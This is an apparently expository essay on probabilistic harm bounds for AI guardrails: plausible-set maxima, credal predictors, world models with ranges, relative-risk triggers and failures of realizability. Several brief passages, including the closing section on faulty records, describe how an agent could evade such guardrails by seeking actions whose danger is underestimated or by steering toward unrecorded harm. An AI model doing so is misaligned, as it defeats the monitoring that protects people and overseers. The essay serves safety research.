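The plausibility level α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller α gives a larger set. The guardrail refuses an action if any hypothesis in the set gives it a probability of harm above the cutoff. For the pump update, the test works out as follows:

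| Hypothesis | Posterior | Running total | Posterior / running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound update | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Occasional conflict | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| Hidden dependency | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

Setting α = 0.05 excludes the hidden-dependency hypothesis. The highest remaining probability of harm is then 0.001, so a guardrail with a cutoff of 0.01 permits the update. Setting α = 0.005 keeps the hypothesis, which raises the bound to 0.2, and the same guardrail blocks the update.

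The set is always finite, even if the list of hypotheses is infinite. The nth-ranked hypothesis has at most 1/n of the running total, because every hypothesis above it has at least as high a posterior. The set therefore has at most 1/α members, or 200 if α is 0.005.

The running total never exceeds 1, so any hypothesis with a posterior of at least α passes the test. By the earlier result, the posterior of the truth stays at or above δ times its prior with probability at least 1 − δ. Designers can therefore keep the truth in the plausible set by choosing

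α < δ × prior of the truth

As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the maximum is at least the true probability of harm for any action. This gives the main theorem: with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every time and for every action the agent might propose. The agent therefore can't evade the bound by timing its action or proposing an unusual one.

### How much prior the truth needs

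The two choices of α in the pump example differ in what they guarantee. At a δ of 0.05, the guarantee for an α of 0.05 requires the truth to have a prior above 1, which is impossible, so the bound of 0.001 has no guarantee at that level. For an α of 0.005, the prior must be above 0.1. If the hidden dependency is true but has a prior of only 0.02, the theorem allows up to a 25% chance that the plausible set will exclude it at some point.

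An α of 0.005 provides 95% protection only if the true hypothesis has a prior above 0.1, and at most nine hypotheses can have a prior that high. With a million equally probable hypotheses, the same protection requires an α below 0.00000005. A system that models the world in any detail will have far more than a million hypotheses.

Cohen and colleagues suggest increasing the weight of the truth by having the learner first watch the demonstrator for a while, then treating the resulting posterior as a new prior. If half of the hypotheses confidently predict one action and half another, a single observation nearly doubles the weight of the truth, so that weight can grow exponentially. It grows slowly if most hypotheses agree about what the learner sees early on. Designers would still have to judge how much weight the truth had gained, since they do not know which hypothesis is true. Cohen and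 colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the truth, but they offer no general method for estimating that prior. They name this and realizability as the main weaknesses of their results.

Another rule, from *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020), does not need the estimate. It keeps every hypothesis whose posterior is more than δ times its prior. By the same argument, the true hypothesis stays in this set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, however small its prior. In the pump example, with δ = 0.05, the hidden dependency would stay if its prior was below 0.2. It would drop out if its prior was higher, because the data would then have cut its probability by more than a factor of 20.

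Waudby-Smith and Ramdas apply their method to problems such as counting coloured balls in an urn, where every draw gives information about the answer. The method has a serious drawback for a guardrail because, before any data arrive, every hypothesis passes the test, including one that predicts catastrophe from every action and has a prior of one in a trillion. The bound is therefore vacuous until evidence counts against each such hypothesis. The plausible set of Bengio and colleagues excludes these hypotheses from the start because they have small priors. For an unprecedented action, then, the prior determines which alarming possibilities the guardrail excludes, and there may be no data to correct it.

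The guarantee also depends on δ. If the plausible set excludes the true hypothesis, the guardrail may permit an action whose true probability of harm is close to 1. The probability that it permits a given action and harm follows is therefore bounded only by C + δ. With a cutoff C of one in a million and a δ of 0.05, nearly all of this bound comes from δ. To reduce δ to one in a million as well, designers would need an α below one in ten million, even if the true hypothesis had a prior of 0.1. A hypothesis with a posterior of one in ten million could then block an action.

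### Exploding bandits

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a ten-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, that give random rewards. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, which the agent can see. An arm's reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists, updates them after each reward, and tends to choose the arms with the highest expected rewards.

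If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes, which counts as harm, and the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues set the threshold at the average reward they would expect from the best arm, about 4. At that threshold, an arm with two paying features causes an explosion about 2% of the time, one with three about 15%, and one with four about 50%. The most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

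The experiment compared four guardrails at several cutoffs across 10,000 episodes. One used the true probability of harm, which would be unavailable to a real guardrail. The other three used the average harm probability, the maximum over the plausible set, and the rule for independent data, whose assumptions do not hold here.

| Probability compared with the cutoff | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
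| True probability | Almost none at low cutoffs, many at 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average | None at low cutoffs, many at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true probability |
| Maximum, α near 0 | Few | Little |
| Maximum, α near 1 | Many | Higher, until early explosions cut episodes short |
| Rule for independent data | Few, as with α near 0 | Little, as with α near 0 |

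Explosions occurred at a cutoff of 0.1 even with perfect knowledge, because the cutoff applies to each action separately. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions, each with a 0.1 probability of harm, would cause an explosion in 93% of episodes. Keeping the risk per episode below 1% would require a cutoff of about 0.0004.

For intermediate values of α, the maximum performed much like the average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions, and sometimes the opposite. The experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the maximum at the settings where an agent can accomplish something.

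The results with α near 0 are the most relevant to the theorem. Every list has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% protection requires an α below about 0.00005, and the theorem gives no guarantee for any α above 0.001. When α is below 0.001, the plausible set at the first step contains all 1,024 lists, including one on which every feature yields a reward. For an arm with five features, the maximum probability of harm is then about 0.8, compared with an average of about 0.15.

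With a cutoff of 0.1, a guardrail that uses this maximum rejects every arm with three or more features. Only about 5% of arms have fewer, so in about 57% of episodes it rejects all ten arms before the agent first acts. The agent then never gets the data that would shrink the plausible set, so the guardrail keeps rejecting every arm. A guardrail that uses the average allows arms with up to four features and rejects all ten at the start in fewer than 1% of episodes. This is a hard case for the bound, since the agent starts with no knowledge of which features give reward and can learn only by taking risks. But a guardrail for unprecedented harms may often face a similar difficulty.

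### A high rate of overestimation

In another 10,000 episodes, Bengio and colleagues checked how often the maximum exceeded the true probability of harm. The agent chose arms at random, with no refusals or explosions. The theorem guarantees that the maximum is an overestimate with a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is negative when α is above 0.001. At larger values of α, the observed frequency was well above this minimum.

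Bengio and colleagues found that guardrails with a large α usually underestimated the probability of harm when it was actually 0.5. The average over all actions concealed this because the high overall rate came from less dangerous actions.

Most arms in this experiment are not very dangerous. Each feature of an arm has a one in four chance of being both present and rewarded, so about 78% of arms have three or fewer rewarded features. A guardrail could overestimate the danger of all these arms, underestimate it for every arm with four or more, and still have an overestimation rate of about 78%.

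A large α tends to produce this kind of error. With α = 0.5, the plausible set at the first step contains only two of the 1,024 equally probable lists, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decides which two. Two arbitrary lists will usually give an arm a middling number of paying features, so a poor arm looks more dangerous than it is and a lucrative one looks safer. The more dangerous an action is, the more its danger can be underestimated, and the guardrail exists to stop dangerous actions. When α is small enough for the theorem to apply, the bound covers both dangerous and harmless actions.

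### Overcaution and computation

More data do not necessarily correct overcaution. Bengio and colleagues note that some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. The copy of the true model in Cohen and Hutter's proof is one example. Suppose a hypothesis agrees with the truth about every past update but predicts that the first update installed during a flood will cut off the water. If its prior is a hundredth of the truth's, its posterior will stay at that ratio until someone installs an update during a flood. It can remain in the plausible set until then if α is below about 0.0099.

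Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor, as Cohen and Hutter did, to demonstrate that some actions are harmless. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops this approach further, but replaces the worst case over models with an ordinary Bayesian average. The agent's prior allows for large negative rewards, although the real ones lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected future reward falls below a fixed level.

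Cohen and Hutter showed only that their agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove how quickly their agent catches up with the best of several mentors, and their safety bound is tighter. The new agent still can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve results beyond the reach of all its mentors. The agent is also impossible to compute exactly.

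Computation is also a problem for the guardrail. The bandit has 1,024 hypotheses, few enough to check one by one, but a realistic system would have too many to list. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to approximate the posterior. Bengio argues that such estimates can approach the true posterior with more computing power and no additional data, so safety might improve as AI systems become more powerful.

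Approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior, because the hypothesis that determines the maximum may be one of the least probable in the set. If its posterior probability is 0.005, a guardrail that draws hypotheses at random from the posterior will miss it in 100 draws about 61% of the time. The guardrail needs about 600 draws for a 95% chance of finding it, or about 30 million if the probability is one in ten million. It has to repeat the search for each proposed action, and missing a hypothesis can only lower the bound. The Scientist AI predictor that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues proposed in 2026 uses an average and does not need this search.

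A complete hypothesis about the world may also be too large to work with. Bengio and colleagues suggest partial hypotheses as a possible solution, and compare them to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, which leave out most of the world. They have not yet derived bounds for such hypotheses. The theorem also does not cover errors in the neural network's estimates. These errors could be especially dangerous if an agent trained to get its actions approved learns to look for actions whose danger the network underestimates. The guardrail would then permit those actions even if the true hypothesis remained in the plausible set.

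## Ways to build a harm bound into an AI system

Nobody yet knows how to search all the plausible hypotheses of a realistic AI system for the one that makes harm most probable. To get a number to compare with the cutoff, designers can instead train a neural network to output a range of probabilities, write an explicit model of the world in which uncertain quantities are ranges, or take a single Bayesian average and leave a safety margin. All three methods require designers to judge which possibilities count, but at different points in the process.

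### Networks that output a range

The simplest learned credal predictor is an ensemble. Designers train perhaps ten networks on the same data and take the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives to each outcome. Other designs get the range from a single network. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) covers an interval neural network called CreINN and develops a network that outputs Dempster–Shafer belief functions.

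Ten networks trained on the same data can agree about an input that is unlike anything in the data. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (October 2026) tests this with networks trained on images of blood cells. A useful predictor should be less certain about a picture of a retina than about one of another blood cell. When a random retina was paired with a random blood cell, an ensemble of ten networks was less certain about the retina only about 7% of the time. A guardrail that took the highest probability of harm from any network in such an ensemble could still get a low probability when it needed a high one.

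The paper's own predictor, CreWare, scores 99.5% on the same comparison. It uses relative likelihood, which is the probability a model assigns to the data divided by the probability the best-fitting model assigns to them. Designers choose a level between 0 and 1 and keep every model whose relative likelihood is at least that high. Unlike the plausible set in the previous section, this method requires no prior.

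For a record of n trials without harm, the best-fitting harm rate is zero, and a rate p has a relative likelihood of (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that stays in the set is therefore

upper P(H) = 1 − level^(1/n)

At a level of 0.05, this is the rule of three again. At 0.15 it is about 1.9/n, and at 0.95 about 0.05/n.

Checking every possible setting of a large network is infeasible, so CreWare considers one input at a time. It uses a trained network's embedding of the input, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar inputs. It gives each training example a weight between 0 and 1 based on how close its embedding is to the new input's, then treats the weights as counts. If the harmless examples near a new input have a total weight of 40, and no examples of harm are nearby, the upper probability of harm is the same as it would be after 40 harmless trials. If an input is far from all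 the training data, the total weight is near zero and the upper probability of harm approaches 1.

The upper probability of harm depends heavily on the level chosen. The paper uses 0.95 in its image tests, which would give an upper probability of about 0.0013 for a weight of 40. If the true rate were ten times that, 40 trials would still pass without harm about 60% of the time. A level of 0.05 gives 0.072, more than fifty times as much. For a harm that has never happened, the predictor is as short of data as any other count-based method, and designers also have to rely on the network's embedding to identify comparable examples. The paper lists this reliance as a limitation and leaves open whether its credal sets can carry formal guarantees.

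### Caution about the worst outcomes

The same paper pairs its predictor with a stricter decision rule than ordinary Gamma-minimax. The rule is meant to lower the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 10%. It subtracts a threshold v from every loss and counts losses below v as zero. It then finds each option's highest expected excess across the credal set and picks the option for which this is lowest. The designers use separate data to set v so that roughly the chosen share of losses exceeds it.

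For a guardrail, this amounts to lowering the cutoff. If refusing costs r and harm costs L, the cutoff falls from r/L to

(r − v) / (L − v)

The water company loses $20,000 by delaying an update and $2 million if pressure fails, which gave it a cutoff of 0.01. With v at $10,000, the cutoff falls to about 0.005. With v at $20,000, it falls to zero, and the guardrail refuses any update whose upper probability of harm is above zero.

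In the paper's sequential test, an agent plans a car's route across a grid using a fixed set of past observations. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells. The car has a 0.1 probability of crashing in each, so about 27% of drives on this route end in a crash. A detour takes 26 steps and avoids the hazards. The short route still has a higher average reward, 20.4 compared with 14 for the detour. The agent has 1,000 crash-free observations of every ordinary cell but between 1 and 50 observations of each hazard cell.

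An agent that maximises expected reward using the observed crash frequencies crashes on about 27% of its drives. Adding the tail rule does not help as long as the record contains no crash, because the estimated crash probability is then zero. When the agent uses the upper probabilities at a relative likelihood level of 0.15 instead, it takes the detour and never crashes, however few observations of the hazards it has.

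This is encouraging, but the upper probabilities are sometimes too low. After 20 crash-free observations of a hazard cell, the upper probability of a crash there is 0.09, just below the true 0.1. A hazard cell produces such a record about 12% of the time. The agent stays safe because it still rates three hazard cells in a row as worse than the detour.

The detour also has a worst case. Each ordinary cell has an upper crash probability of 0.0019, and these combine to 0.046 over the detour's 25 intermediate cells. If the agent had only 100 observations of each ordinary cell, the detour's figure would be about 0.38. The short route's figure after 20 crash-free observations of each hazard would be about 0.30, so the safe route would look more dangerous. These calculations treat the crash rate in each cell as a separate unknown. If designers assumed that all ordinary cells share one rate, the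 original 25,000 observations along the detour would give a worst case of about 0.002 instead of 0.046.

CreWare was tested in a simulated hospital, where the system sends each patient home, treats them for flu or admits them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis carries a penalty of 20, and admitting a healthy one carries a penalty of 8. Only about 6 of the 120 septic patients in the training data have an unusual set of symptoms. Compared with acting on a single estimate, CreWare with the tail rule cuts the average penalty in the worst 10% of cases from 10.2 to 6.7, but raises the overall average from 1.63 to 1.97. An ensemble with the same rule also reduces the worst penalties, but only by sending nearly everyone to intensive care, at roughly three times the average penalty. With 30 of the unusual cases in the training data, the ensemble does slightly better than CreWare.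 The method therefore helps most when data are scarce, which is when a guardrail needs help. However, sepsis was one of three conditions that the designers had listed in advance, with a known penalty for every mistake.

### A model of the world with ranges in it

When there are few past cases to count, designers can instead model how the world works. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems around a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A program called a verifier must prove that the system meets the specification in that model, or give an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

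Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model has to allow for Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can reasonably express as a single probability. They suggest, for example, giving each person in the model a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check all of them, because people are too complex for a model of them to be both accurate and readable.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, built a small programming language for models of this kind. In one of their examples, a robot crosses a road in two moves, the first to the middle and the second to the far side. Each move succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, and a robot that fails to move stays where it is. Let a and b be the success probabilities of the two attempts. The robot ends up in the middle of the road if exactly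 one attempt succeeds, which has probability

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b

With b fixed, this changes linearly with a, and the same is true the other way round. The highest and lowest values therefore occur when both a and b are at the ends of their ranges, and four calculations are enough, two of which give the same result:

| Success probabilities of the two attempts | Middle of the road | Far side | Still at the start |
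|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| One 0.6, the other 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Both 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

If harm means being in the middle after two attempts, its lower probability is 0.18 and its upper probability is 0.48. A guardrail with a cutoff of 0.2 on the upper probability would stop the robot from setting out.

The designers also have to say whether the two attempts share one unknown success probability or have separate ones. The choice doesn't affect the 0.48, but it matters if harm means stepping into the road on the first attempt and stalling on the second, which has probability a(1 − b). With separate unknowns, the upper probability is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. With a shared one, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because both attempts are equally likely to succeed. In Liell-Cock and Staton's language, every unknown has a name, and the compiler rejects programs that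 would accidentally link two parts by reusing a name. In a neural network, such assumptions would be hard to find, but here designers have to state them where others can check them.

The number of calculations doubles with every unknown, so a model with 30 unknowns needs about a billion, and computing the exact bounds is intractable in general. Liell-Cock and Staton offer two shortcuts. Gradient search adjusts the unknowns step by step to make the outcome worse, but it can get stuck before it finds the worst case, so its answer may be too low. Interval arithmetic carries the ranges through the whole calculation in one pass. Its upper bound is never too low, but it may be much too high because the method doesn't require the probabilities of success and failure to add up to 1. Applied directly to the formula for the robot, it combines a 0.9 chance of success with a 0.4 chance of failure in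 the same attempt and gives an upper probability of 0.72 instead of 0.48. A guardrail could use interval arithmetic first, permit whatever passes, and run the exact calculation only for the rest.

The 0.48 is correct if the success probabilities are between 0.6 and 0.9, which the calculation does not test. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide, from black-box simulators at the low end, through causal models that experts have fully audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. They also show that if a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved within it holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.001, this lower bound falls to about 37% over 1,000 steps.

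Some critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough to support a harm bound. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for writing the assumptions down. They also argue, less convincingly, that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a model inside an AI system may not be one that people can extract, read or verify.

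The largest public attempt to build such tools is the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. The programme originally aimed to persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann concludes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. ARIA has also cancelled the part of the programme that was to train specialised AI systems, and moved its £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. According to an interview published by ARIA (2025), it did so because many of the capabilities this work was meant to produce now seem likely to arrive soon anyway.

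According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the £59 million programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and has dropped a planned funding round for physical systems. Ammann's list of possible applications still includes water supply, and the plan's research goals include models with imprecise probabilities. So for now the programme is more likely to help prove that the pump controllers' software is correct than to bound the probability that an update cuts off the water.

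### An average with a safety margin

Ammann gives an example of a specification that limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 also makes this comparison, but with a single posterior average instead of a maximum over hypotheses. Before releasing an answer, it asks its predictor for the probability of the harm event H if the system releases the answer, and again if the system gives no answer. The predictor treats the release as an intervention, so it estimates what the answer would cause. The guardrail then calculates

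rise = log-odds of H with the answer − log-odds of H without it

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the log-odds rises by a set amount or more, the guardrail returns "no prediction" instead of the answer.

The trigger responds to relative changes in risk, which can differ greatly from absolute ones:

| Probability of harm without the answer | With the answer | Rise in log-odds | Rise in probability |
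|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 6.9 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.499 |

With a trigger of 1, the guardrail withholds the first answer and releases the second, although the second raises the probability of harm by about 100,000 times as much. A cutoff of 0.01 on the probability itself would release the first and withhold the second.

A relative trigger is useful for rare harms because designers don't need to know the absolute level of a risk that nobody can measure. If the predictor underestimates both small probabilities by a factor of ten, the relative rise hardly changes. But this works only for errors that affect both estimates equally. If the predictor overlooks a danger that the answer itself creates, only one of the two probabilities is too low.

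The trigger also cannot detect a rise in the probability of harm that stays below a small floor. Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below this floor with the floor itself to avoid infinite values, but they do not specify its value. The 6.9 in the first row of the table requires a floor of one in a billion or lower. With a floor of one in a million, both probabilities in that row are treated as one in a million, and the rise is zero.

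Suppose the agent at the water company submits its update to such a guardrail, and the probability of losing pressure without the update is 0.001. The average harm probability with the update was 0.0021, a rise of about 0.74 in log probability, so a trigger of 1 would not block it. If the hidden dependency is real, the true rise is about 5.5. Lowering the trigger to 0.7 would stop the update, but would also block harmless actions that roughly double a tiny risk. The margin is meant to cover errors in approximating the posterior, whereas the maximum addresses a posterior that gives the true hypothesis too little weight.

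The comparison with "no prediction" makes sense only if withholding is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that when withholding carries its own risks, designers need a separate analysis to set the trigger. For an agent's actions, designers also need a cautious default action.

Many small rises can also add up. If each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05, and the effects add, the total rise is 5 and the odds are about 148 times higher, yet no single answer comes near a trigger of 1. The paper therefore adds a condition called guardrail adequacy. Compared with never answering, a guardrail using the exact posterior must not raise the log-odds of harm over a whole deployment by more than a second, system-wide limit. The rule for single answers does not guarantee guardrail adequacy, so designers have to check or assume it. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed risk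 budget among the answers but leave the details for later work. The condition also measures harm by the posterior itself, so a guardrail can meet it even if the posterior misses a hazard.

The paper's main theorem bounds the probability of a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that hides harm. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar training losses, times the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both factors should be small but say that neither can be computed directly in practice. In their illustration, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the predictor misjudges 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, and a single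 blind spot could cause thousands of these errors at once.

The argument applies to harms that require many coordinated errors, but the pump update can cause harm after one wrong estimate. The paper also excludes mistakes that result from too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, attacks through malicious inputs, and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. The theorem doesn't protect against a hidden dependency, however well the training goes.

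### Acting without a number

Developers sometimes apply the logic of an upper bound without calculating one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added the protections of its "AI Safety Level 3", which Dalrymple and colleagues describe as covering systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that level of risk for earlier models. It added the protections because it could no longer do so, although it had not established that Claude Opus 4 was that dangerous. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for the limits of their tests, later improvements in a model's abilities and the possibility that people get around its safeguards.

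Under these rules, developers don't have to defend a figure such as 0.2, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to go ahead. But a strict enough standard makes it impossible to rule anything out, as a vacuous bound does, while a loose one can be met with a few reassuring tests. Such a rule therefore restrains a developer only if it specifies, before anyone runs the tests, which results would count as ruling out the danger.

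## When the true hypothesis is missing from the set

Whether a developer rules out a danger by running tests or by taking a maximum over hypotheses, the conclusion covers only the possibilities that a person or program has listed. The theorem of Bengio and colleagues limits the chance that misleading data will remove the true hypothesis from the plausible set. It gives no protection under misspecification, when the true hypothesis was never in the hypothesis set.

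### The step that fails

Realizability requires that one of the hypotheses exactly match the process that generates the data, including the probability of harm under that process, and that this hypothesis have a prior above zero. The main theorem also requires a plausibility level α below δ times that prior, so no positive α is small enough if the prior is zero.

The proof fails at the step that keeps the posterior probability of the true hypothesis from falling toward zero. The expected value of the inverse posterior stays constant only because the true hypothesis assigns each observation its true probability. This is not guaranteed for a hypothesis that is merely close to the truth.

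In the earlier example, a hidden dependency made each installation fail with probability 0.2, and the inverse posterior started at 10 and had an expected value of 10 after one installation. Now suppose the real failure rate is 0.1, but the set still contains only 0.2 and 0. After one installation, the inverse posterior rises to 12.25 with probability 0.9 or falls to 1 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is about 11.1. Fourteen successful installations in a row would push the 0.2 hypothesis below its floor of 0.005, and the probability of such a run is now 23% instead of 4.4%. The 0.2 hypothesis overstates the risk, so keeping it would have given a safe bound, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the chance of losing it is at most 5%.

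Realizability is a strong assumption. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, point out that no Bayesian can include every possible truth in a prior, in practice or in theory. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, adds that an agent cannot hold a hypothesis with greater computational complexity than its own. The agent that maintains the pumps would have to describe a world that includes itself and the engineers and attackers who react to it.

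### Close on past data, wrong about harm

When the set lacks the true hypothesis and the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy to the truth, which are those that predict the data best on average.

Gelb gives two examples, one mild and one bad, of a forecaster who wrongly assumes that a coin has a fixed bias. The forecaster estimates the probability of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). In the mild example, the coin alternates strictly between heads and tails, and the estimate approaches 1/2, which is the best the forecaster's hypotheses allow. In the bad example, the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the forecaster gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that just came up, but the next run, which is twice as long, consists entirely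 of the other side.

Sometimes the posterior never settles. Bengio and colleagues consider a fair coin and two hypotheses that are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. If these give heads a probability of 0.8 and 0.2, each head multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by four and each tail divides them by four. An ordinary result of 55 heads and 45 tails therefore produces odds of about a million to one in favour of a false hypothesis. As the flips continue, those odds will reverse infinitely often.

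Rare harms have little influence on which hypothesis comes closest. Suppose each installation also produces a routine sensor reading that is either high or low, independently of harm, and the set contains two hypotheses:

| | Truth | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a high reading | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Probability of harm | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Relative entropy per installation | 0 | 0.00036 | 0.0018 |

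Hypothesis B gives the correct harm rate but is slightly wrong about the sensor. Hypothesis A understates the harm rate a hundredfold, yet the posterior concentrates on A because every installation produces a sensor reading and only one in 10,000 causes harm. Harm outcomes therefore have little influence on the posterior, and they have none when nobody has taken the action. The data then contain no outcomes of the action, so a hypothesis can give it any probability of harm without fitting the data any worse.

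In the extreme case, every hypothesis in the set gives the pump update a harm probability of 0.000001 when the true probability is 0.1. The lower and upper probabilities are then both 0.000001, so a guardrail with a cutoff of 0.01 permits the update whatever the value of α. The equal bounds show only that the hypotheses agree. They may agree because the same people built them from the same data, just as an ensemble of networks trained on blood cells could agree about a picture of a retina.

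Observing harm would not correct this mistake. If every hypothesis assigns a failure the same fixed probability, Bayes' rule leaves the posteriors unchanged, and the bound is still 0.000001 after fifty failures.

The calculation can't show that the true hypothesis is missing, so someone has to check for that separately. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, reject the view that posterior probabilities are all there is to Bayesian inference, and treat model checking as a way to look for errors. In this example, a check would work quickly, because the true chance of at least one failure in ten installations is 65%, but under every hypothesis in the set it is about 1 in 100,000. However, the check can detect the problem only after a failure, which the guardrail was supposed to prevent.

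### None of the above

An obvious fix is to add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the others is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed this idea in 1970, and Wenmackers and Romeijn develop it mathematically in *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016).

Their example is a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. This result has a probability of 0.0000000001 under the first hypothesis and 0.00032 under the second, so if she began with even odds, she now favours the second by more than three million to one. She then considers that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. If she gives the three hypotheses equal priors, the posterior probability that the kitchen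 is careless falls from almost 1 to about 0.0003.

She can do this calculation only after thinking of the contaminated strips. Until then, that possibility is part of the catch-all, which Wenmackers and Romeijn define as every probability function that no listed hypothesis covers. Because the catch-all includes so many functions, it gives no definite probability to five positive tests or any other result. In a guardrail, its probability of harm could be anything up to 1. If the guardrail counts the catch-all as plausible, the upper bound becomes 1 and is vacuous; otherwise the bound doesn't change. Data can't settle whether to count it, because Bayes' rule can't update a hypothesis that gives the data no definite probability.

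Shimony suggested giving the catch-all hypothesis no numerical prior. In one version of their method, Wenmackers and Romeijn go further and make every probability conditional on the truth being among the listed hypotheses. A guardrail can do the same, but its bound then holds only on that condition.

Designers could instead give the catch-all some content by writing an alarmist hypothesis, which predicts certain harm from any new kind of action. Like the earlier hypothesis about updates during a flood, it agrees with the truth, or with the best approximation in the set, about everything the agent has done so far, so past data cannot change its weight relative to the hypothesis it copies. Suppose the data have eliminated all other hypotheses, and the alarmist hypothesis has a posterior of 0.01 and the one it copies has 0.99. The guardrail then refuses every new kind of action if α is below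 0.01 and ignores the alarmist hypothesis if α is above 0.01.

A low α protects against missing hypotheses, but only by forbidding everything new. It keeps the alarmist hypothesis in the set, which raises the upper probability of harm from any new kind of action to 1, and an upper probability of 1 can't be too low. A high α excludes the alarmist hypothesis, but only because the designers chose to exclude it, without data for or against that choice. If a mentor takes a new kind of action and no harm follows, the result refutes the alarmist hypothesis. But the designers' reasons for including that hypothesis apply equally to another one that predicts harm from the next new kind of action.

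The catch-all can also reserve prior weight for hypotheses that people think of later. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off" and objected that later theories would receive smaller and smaller priors. That would be a serious defect in a guardrail. Suppose the catch-all starts with a weight of 0.1 and each new hypothesis takes half of the remaining weight. The tenth gets a prior of about 0.0001, so if it is the true one, 95% protection requires an α below 0.000005.

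Adding hypotheses also weakens the guarantees for those already in the set. A standard Bayesian whose set contains the truth is certain to eventually predict accurately. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that the method of Wenmackers and Romeijn lacks this guarantee, because an endless series of false new hypotheses can keep taking probability from the true one. New hypotheses also have an unfair advantage, since people devise them to fit data they have already seen. In one example, a new hypothesis that fits ten past observations perfectly needs a prior of only about 1/200 to reach a posterior of 1/10.

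Sterkenburg and de Heide restore convergence by not counting earlier data as evidence for new hypotheses and by limiting the total prior probability those hypotheses can receive. The inspector's hypothesis that the strips are contaminated would then start at its prior, despite the five positive tests. If a near miss at the pumping station made the engineers think of a new hazard, the near miss would not count as evidence for it.

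### When the record is wrong

A guardrail learns about harm from records, and the records may be wrong. Suppose one hypothesis defines H as a real loss of water pressure, and another defines it as a loss that the monitoring system records. They predict the same data while the monitoring works, so their posterior odds stay at the prior odds. If a district then loses pressure but the log shows normal readings, the log is improbable under the first hypothesis and expected under the second, so the posterior shifts towards the wrong definition of harm.

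Such a failure also breaks realizability, because the hypothesis with the right definition of harm no longer describes how the data arise. The theorem's guarantee then no longer applies to that hypothesis. An agent could cause this deliberately by steering towards states in which the system records no harm even though harm has occurred.

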